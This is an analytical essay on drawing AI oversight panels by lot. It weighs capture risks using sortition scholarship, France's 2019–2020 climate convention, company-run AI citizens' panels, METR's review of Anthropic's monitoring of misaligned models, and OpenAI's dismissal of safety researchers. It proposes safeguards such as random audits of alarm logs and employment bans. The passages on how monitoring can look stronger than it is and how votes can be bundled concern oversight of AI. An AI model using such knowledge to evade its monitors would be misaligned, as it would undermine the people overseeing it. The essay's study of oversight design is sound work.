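Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, compare elected legislatures with "lottocracy", a system in which citizens drawn by lot make the laws. They see no good reason to think that lottocracy would be harder to capture, and their argument has four main steps:

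1. Rich interests will still want influence when the selection rule changes. They can shape public opinion before the draw, and court the winners after it.
2. Members can profit from being helpful. If a trade group is known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs, it never has to offer anyone a bribe. A politician who sells out may lose the next election, but somebody drawn for a single term has no next election to lose.
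3. Newcomers know little about the subject, so they depend on civil servants and lobbyists. Training them helps, but somebody has to run the training and decide what counts as relevant.
4. Longer terms would make members less dependent on officials, but would also give companies more time to cultivate them. A designer who reduces one kind of capture therefore increases the other.

They also consider three defences and find each weak. A sense of civic duty will restrain some members, but honesty could cost the others a great deal of money. Harsh penalties of the Athenian kind would deter people from serving, and those still willing might be unusual in ways that no quota can correct. The members' resemblance to the public doesn't help much either, because holding office gives them something to sell that the public doesn't have.

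Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object to lottocracy on broader grounds in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). According to Pénigaud de Mourgues in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, they think an equal chance of ruling is a poor substitute for political equality. Voters choose between programmes, which limits what their representatives can do until the next election. Under lottocracy, a few people decide as they see fit and nearly everyone else has no say. An assembly that claims to embody the people also has little reason to justify its decisions to them. Lafont calls the result "blind deference" in *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), an edited panel discussion. If a company misled such an assembly, nobody outside the assembly would have a formal way to correct the mistake.

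Both arguments compare lotteries with elections, but hardly any AI overseers are elected. The trustees at Anthropic and the directors on OpenAI's safety committee don't answer to the public, so drawing their successors by lot would not take away anyone's vote. Barring politicians from re-election removes a safeguard, because those who want another term have to please the voters. But an evaluator who wants another contract has to please the company, so ending reappointment removes a source of pressure.

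The argument about information is harder to answer. It applies fully to ordinary citizens judging an AI model, and to some extent even to specialists, because they see only what the company shows them.

### Narrow questions and single subjects

Bagg accepts much of this argument in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. Laws affect one another, so citizens who had to write them would need years of training, and whoever provided the training would gain a great deal of power. Regulators who rely on an industry for information often favour it by default, and Bagg sees no reason citizens would do better.

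But he thinks the problem comes from the size of the task. His alternative is a "citizen oversight jury", which meets for a few days or weeks to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the officials who approved a merger favoured a private interest at the public's expense. The law fixes the question and the standard of proof in advance. An advocate for each side presents the evidence, so members don't depend on a supposedly neutral official. Service is compulsory, which prevents the jury from filling up with enthusiasts. The jury might have the power to overturn a decision, or only to send it to judges or experts for further review.

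Bagg argues that the advantages of a lottery outweigh the risks for a task this small. Nobody can choose friendly members, and ordinary people have less to gain than career officials from an industry's goodwill. They are also less likely to share the blind spots of the political class. A company could still try cash or threats, but these are easier to police than the unspoken prospect of a job.

Landa and Pevnick reject compulsory service because they think it restricts freedom too much, but they are discussing long terms in a legislature. Many countries already require a week or two of jury duty.

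For AI, it is hard to find questions that are narrow enough. "Is this model safe?" is too broad. A jury could more easily decide whether a company gave its evaluator every failed test, or whether it followed its own published rules when it released a model. Even then, whoever writes the question can leave out the main danger, and a company can fully comply with a rule that is too weak.

The advantages Bagg describes are also smaller if the jurors are experts. The two hundred specialists in the earlier examples may hope to work for the companies they judge, and they have probably absorbed some of the industry's assumptions. This suggests using separate panels, with ordinary citizens judging whether a company kept to its obligations and specialists judging the technical evidence.

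The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends the more ambitious idea that Bagg rejects. Boston Review's essay on his book *Lottocracy* describes twenty legislatures, each responsible for a single subject, such as water, and made up of 450 members drawn by lot. Members serve three years, and a third leave each year. In an interview published by the University of Virginia School of Law, Guerrero says a central part of the design is the "learning phases", in which members hear from experts, advocates and people affected by a policy.

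Guerrero answers most of the critics' premises. He argues that members who spend three years on one subject will be less ignorant than Landa and Pevnick fear. To keep officials from choosing friendly experts, he suggests that a lottery could draw the experts from a database while experienced members oversee the process. He also doubts that advertising before the draw would do much, because it can make voters like a candidate but gives a future legislator little guidance on the details of a law. Landa and Pevnick reply that rich groups could promote a broad ideology instead, and then celebrate and reward the members who champion it.

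The reviewer finds gaps in the other safeguards. The experts in the database may already be captured. Advocacy and citizens' groups submit the proposals that members consider, and the groups with the most time and money are likely to represent special interests. An industry could bury a proposal for stricter rules under dozens of distracting ones. The reviewer adds that any rule against rewarding former members with jobs could also apply to elected politicians, which weakens Guerrero's case against elections but not the case for such a rule on an AI board.

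### Who steered the French climate convention

France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 is the best available test of these arguments. It lasted nine months and cost €6.7 million. Thirty social scientists followed it closely, and their paper, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), describes how much power the organisers had over the 150 members.

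The prime minister set the target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He also named the two heads of a governance committee, who appointed its thirteen other regular members. The committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. These topics mainly concern energy demand, so the convention hardly discussed energy supply, including the future of nuclear power.

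The committee also chose most of the speakers at its own discretion. It didn't always make clear which speakers were academics and which were campaigners, and it didn't act on several of the members' requests for speakers. Experts who disagreed typically spoke in turn, with no opportunity to challenge each other's evidence. One of the committee's heads also gave evidence as an expert. In a survey at the final session, 92 percent of the 65 members who replied counted the outside experts among the main sources of their opinions.

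Members learned the rules for the final vote only hours before it began. They had to vote on 44 blocks of up to thirteen measures instead of on each measure separately. They approved 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 percent of the vote, although a typical member had helped write only about a fifth of the measures. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block raised approval.

Combining measures into a single vote can change whether they pass. If three members of a nine-member board strongly want measure A, three want B and three want C, and everyone mildly dislikes the two measures they didn't ask for, each measure would lose six to three in a separate vote, but all three could pass unanimously as a package. Whoever arranges the votes on an AI oversight board could use the same method to attach a weak monitoring rule to a set of popular safety measures.

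Still, the members were not docile. At the start, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax. When economists came to discuss the tax at the second session, a few members angrily interrupted, saying that they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. One of them cited a question from the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda. The researchers later agreed that a few of their questions could seem biased, and reworded them. The tax never returned to the agenda, and in the end 57 percent of those voting supported a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase.

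The members also refused to send their technical measures to a referendum, although prominent organisers had encouraged this. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers had considerable influence but that the members kept full responsibility for the result.

Pénigaud de Mourgues, who took part in that study and also observed a later French convention, is more worried. He found members very compliant towards the organisers and "alarmingly unaware" of the organisers' influence on their work. In his view, the facilitators really directed the discussions, with few checks on what they did. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Members resisted when somebody openly pushed them towards a carbon tax or a referendum, but when a subject was missing from the programme, there was no open pressure for them to resist.

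The convention's host, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, had its own interests. The council is an official advisory body, and its people held seven of the governance committee's fifteen regular seats. President Macron had talked of replacing it, so a successful convention could help it survive. The final report recommended giving the council a larger role in citizen participation, a proposal unrelated to emissions. The members may have sincerely liked the idea, but the council should not have been in a position to benefit.

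Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention* (2020) is more relaxed about the possibility that experts influence citizens, which it considers better than leaving citizens under-informed. Terra Nova, a think tank, isn't a neutral judge, because its director, Thierry Pech, co-chaired the governance committee.

### What became of the French proposals

The convention provides less evidence about pressure from industry, because companies could still influence the result after the members had gone home. Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter". When he received the 149 measures, he accepted 146 and rejected a change to the preamble of the constitution, a 4 percent tax on company dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

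The government then rewrote the proposals as a bill, amid negotiations with lobbyists. Its own study estimated that the bill would achieve between half and two thirds of the target, and France's High Council on Climate thought even this was too optimistic. The National Assembly alone received more than 7,000 proposed amendments. A referendum on changing the first article of the constitution never took place, because Macron couldn't get the required parliamentary support.

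In February 2021 the members met again to grade the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, and only 2.5 when asked how far it would achieve the target fairly. About twenty members gave zeros regardless of how closely the government had followed a measure, apparently in protest. Without those twenty, the first average would still have been only about 4.2. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* (Vergne) gives a much more favourable count of adopted measures, but doesn't show how many of them the government weakened first.

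An AI company that expects a government to weaken a panel's advice has little reason to risk bribing the panel. The good behaviour of advisory assemblies is therefore weak evidence of how a panel that could stop a release would behave. Landa and Pevnick make the same point about experiments in deliberation, where little depends on what the participants decide. Pénigaud de Mourgues goes further and says nobody knows whether drawn members with real power would resist lobbying better or worse than politicians.

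### Panels on AI

Citizens' panels on AI have had even less power, and AI companies have organised some of the best-known ones. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's researchers then removed duplicates, combined similar statements, rewrote them to fit the company's training method and trained an experimental model on the result. Lawyers did a similar job on the French proposals, but the French members could at least reject legal wording that misrepresented them.

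The same year, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about AI chatbots, with roughly 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Working with a university gives a company less control over the discussion, but Meta still decided what to do with the answers, as it had with its forums on bullying. In 2025 Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal joined a Stanford forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. When a forum has several sponsors, no single company can easily shape the programme for its own benefit, but the sponsors may all prefer to avoid the same questions.

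The Belgian government also convened sixty randomly selected people in early 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, to discuss how the EU should approach AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act, so the panel could influence only what came later.

None of these groups could delay a model or demand a company's internal records. They may well have told the organisers something useful about public opinion, but they didn't perform oversight, and a company that cites them as evidence of outside control is claiming too much.

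### When the overseers are experts

Experts are harder to mislead, but they also depend on the company for evidence. For example, in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. METR put less weight on the company's safeguards. Examples that don't appear in the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

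Nine independent specialists with only the public material would probably have overrated the monitoring, even with a fair draw and a secret ballot. METR also said it wasn't confident its methods would have detected a higher risk, so access to more evidence didn't fully solve the problem even for experienced evaluators.

Evaluators also learn from conversations with employees, over whom a company has a lot of power. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

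The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The published accounts don't settle who is right. Companies need rules about secrets, and a researcher can break them with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. A lottery can't protect an evaluator's informants. It would help to agree, before an assessment starts, on a written list of what staff may tell evaluators, and to have an outside arbitrator decide whether someone has broken the rules. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss that person until the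 arbitrator has decided.

### Staff, witnesses and evidence

An independent secretariat, with its own budget and no connection to the companies, could protect members from a biased briefing. The French case shows that a public institution can also lack independence if its future depends on the result. But a permanent secretariat would soon become a target for influence, because its staff remain while members come and go. Bagg expects powerful interests to make extraordinary efforts to influence the people who run a body chosen by lot.

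An AI authority could make it harder to influence members by drawing the facilitators for each case from an accredited list. The panel should be able to dismiss them, add subjects to its own agenda and split a block of proposals into separate votes. At the end, members could privately report any pressure they had noticed to an auditor. Their reports wouldn't reveal a subject that had never come up, so the authority should also publish the programme early enough for outsiders to point out what is missing.

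Drawing the expert witnesses by lot, as Guerrero suggests, stops an official friendly to the industry from choosing them, but it reproduces any bias in the list. Suppose twelve of the twenty people who understand a particular danger receive money from the industry. If a lottery picks five of the twenty, most of the witnesses will be industry-funded in about 70 percent of draws, and all five will be in about 5 percent.

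It seems better to let the company name two witnesses, let an advocate for the public name two, and draw the fifth at random. The panel would then always hear both sides. Each side's witnesses should be able to question the other's, which the French experts could rarely do. The advocate needs a budget comparable to the company's, since otherwise the company will have the better-prepared case.

Equal numbers can also mislead. If nineteen of the twenty specialists agree and the company calls the other one, a panel may think that the field is evenly split. The authority could ask everyone on the list to answer the main questions in writing before the hearing and give the panel the totals. The French organisers considered staging debates between experts but decided that the format didn't suit climate change. Debates are better suited to a decision about releasing a model, because the company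 is asking for permission and can fairly be required to answer objections.

Even a good secretariat and honest witnesses cannot tell the panel about documents the company has withheld. The power to demand evidence is therefore probably the most important remedy, and random selection can help the panel use it. Suppose a company's monitoring system has raised 1,000 alarms, and staff wrongly ignored fifty of them. If the company picks forty cases to show the panel, it can leave out all fifty. If the panel draws forty at random from the complete log, it has about an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one of the fifty.

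This works only if the log is complete, so an evaluator should trigger some alarms itself and check that they appear. The panel also needs legal authority to see the material, because under a voluntary agreement the company decides, case by case, which requests go too far. That authority should come with penalties for hiding material and secure handling of real trade secrets.

### Short terms and later jobs

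Laboratory experiments suggest that short terms reduce bribery. In 2004 the economist Klaus Abbink tested staff rotation with a game in which a player acting as a firm could pay a player acting as an official. The official could then make a decision that benefited the firm and harmed the other participants. Nothing forced either side to keep a bargain, so bribery depended on trust. In one version the same two people played throughout, and in the other each firm met a new official every round. Changing partners significantly reduced the size of the bribes and the number of harmful decisions that resulted from them.

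The experiment fits a small private deal better than a large AI company, because a firm that meets a stranger in a laboratory has no reputation. A real company can build one by treating former overseers generously, as Landa and Pevnick point out, so each new member already knows what to expect. Rotation also does nothing to counter a biased briefing, and may make it more effective, because new members have less experience with which to question it.

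How much experience a board loses depends on how its members rotate. If it takes a year to learn the subject, a board that replaces all nine members every year never has an experienced one. With three-year terms and three new members each year, six of the nine always have at least a year's experience, but the company has up to three years to befriend each member. Bagg's short-lived juries avoid this trade-off for simple questions, but staggered terms look better for technical ones, provided that strict rules also govern the jobs members take afterwards.

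Those rules matter because a job offer can be worth far more than most bribes. Suppose a member believes that a record friendly to a company raises their chance of a job there by ten percentage points, and that the job would pay an extra $500,000 over several years. That record is then worth $50,000 to them, even though nobody has promised anything. A secret ballot weakens the incentive, but a company can still guess members' views from their questions.

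Banning members from working for the industry for, say, three years after they leave the board would reduce, but not eliminate, the value of a future job as a reward for leniency. The ban would have to cover consulting, research grants and shares as well as salaries, and apply to every AI company, since a rival might reward the same leniency. Members would need proper compensation, because otherwise only people who were rich, retired or securely employed elsewhere could afford to serve.

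Landa and Pevnick's warning about self-selection applies here too, though in this case the effect might be useful. The people most likely to refuse are those who most want to work for an AI company. If the ban led twenty of the forty loyalists and forty of the other 160 specialists to withdraw, the loyalists' chance of a majority on a nine-member board would fall from 1.7 to about 0.3 percent. (The withdrawal figures are invented, and the board would also lose some very capable people.)

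### Requiring an answer

The French members' experience suggests that even an independent panel needs some leverage over whoever receives its findings, since a president's promise was evidently not enough. Giraudet and colleagues want governments to commit in advance to a procedure for following up an assembly's proposals, and Terra Nova wants a legal framework for future conventions.

*Constituency juries* proposes a stronger arrangement for politicians, in which citizens drawn by lot would hear regular accounts from their elected representative and could impose sanctions. This partly answers Lafont's complaint about deference, because voters would still choose the representative while the jury checked what that person did. An AI authority could similarly require a company's chief executive to appear before a panel six months after the panel's report and explain what the company had done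 about each finding.

A duty to respond does little if the company can meet it with a polite reply that lacks substance. For each finding, the company should have to either accept it and say what it will change and by when, or say which evidence it disputes. The authority should publish the finding and the answer together, leaving out only material that an outside arbitrator agrees is secret. If the finding concerns a serious danger, the release should stay on hold until the panel has seen the answer, so that the company gains nothing by delaying its reply.
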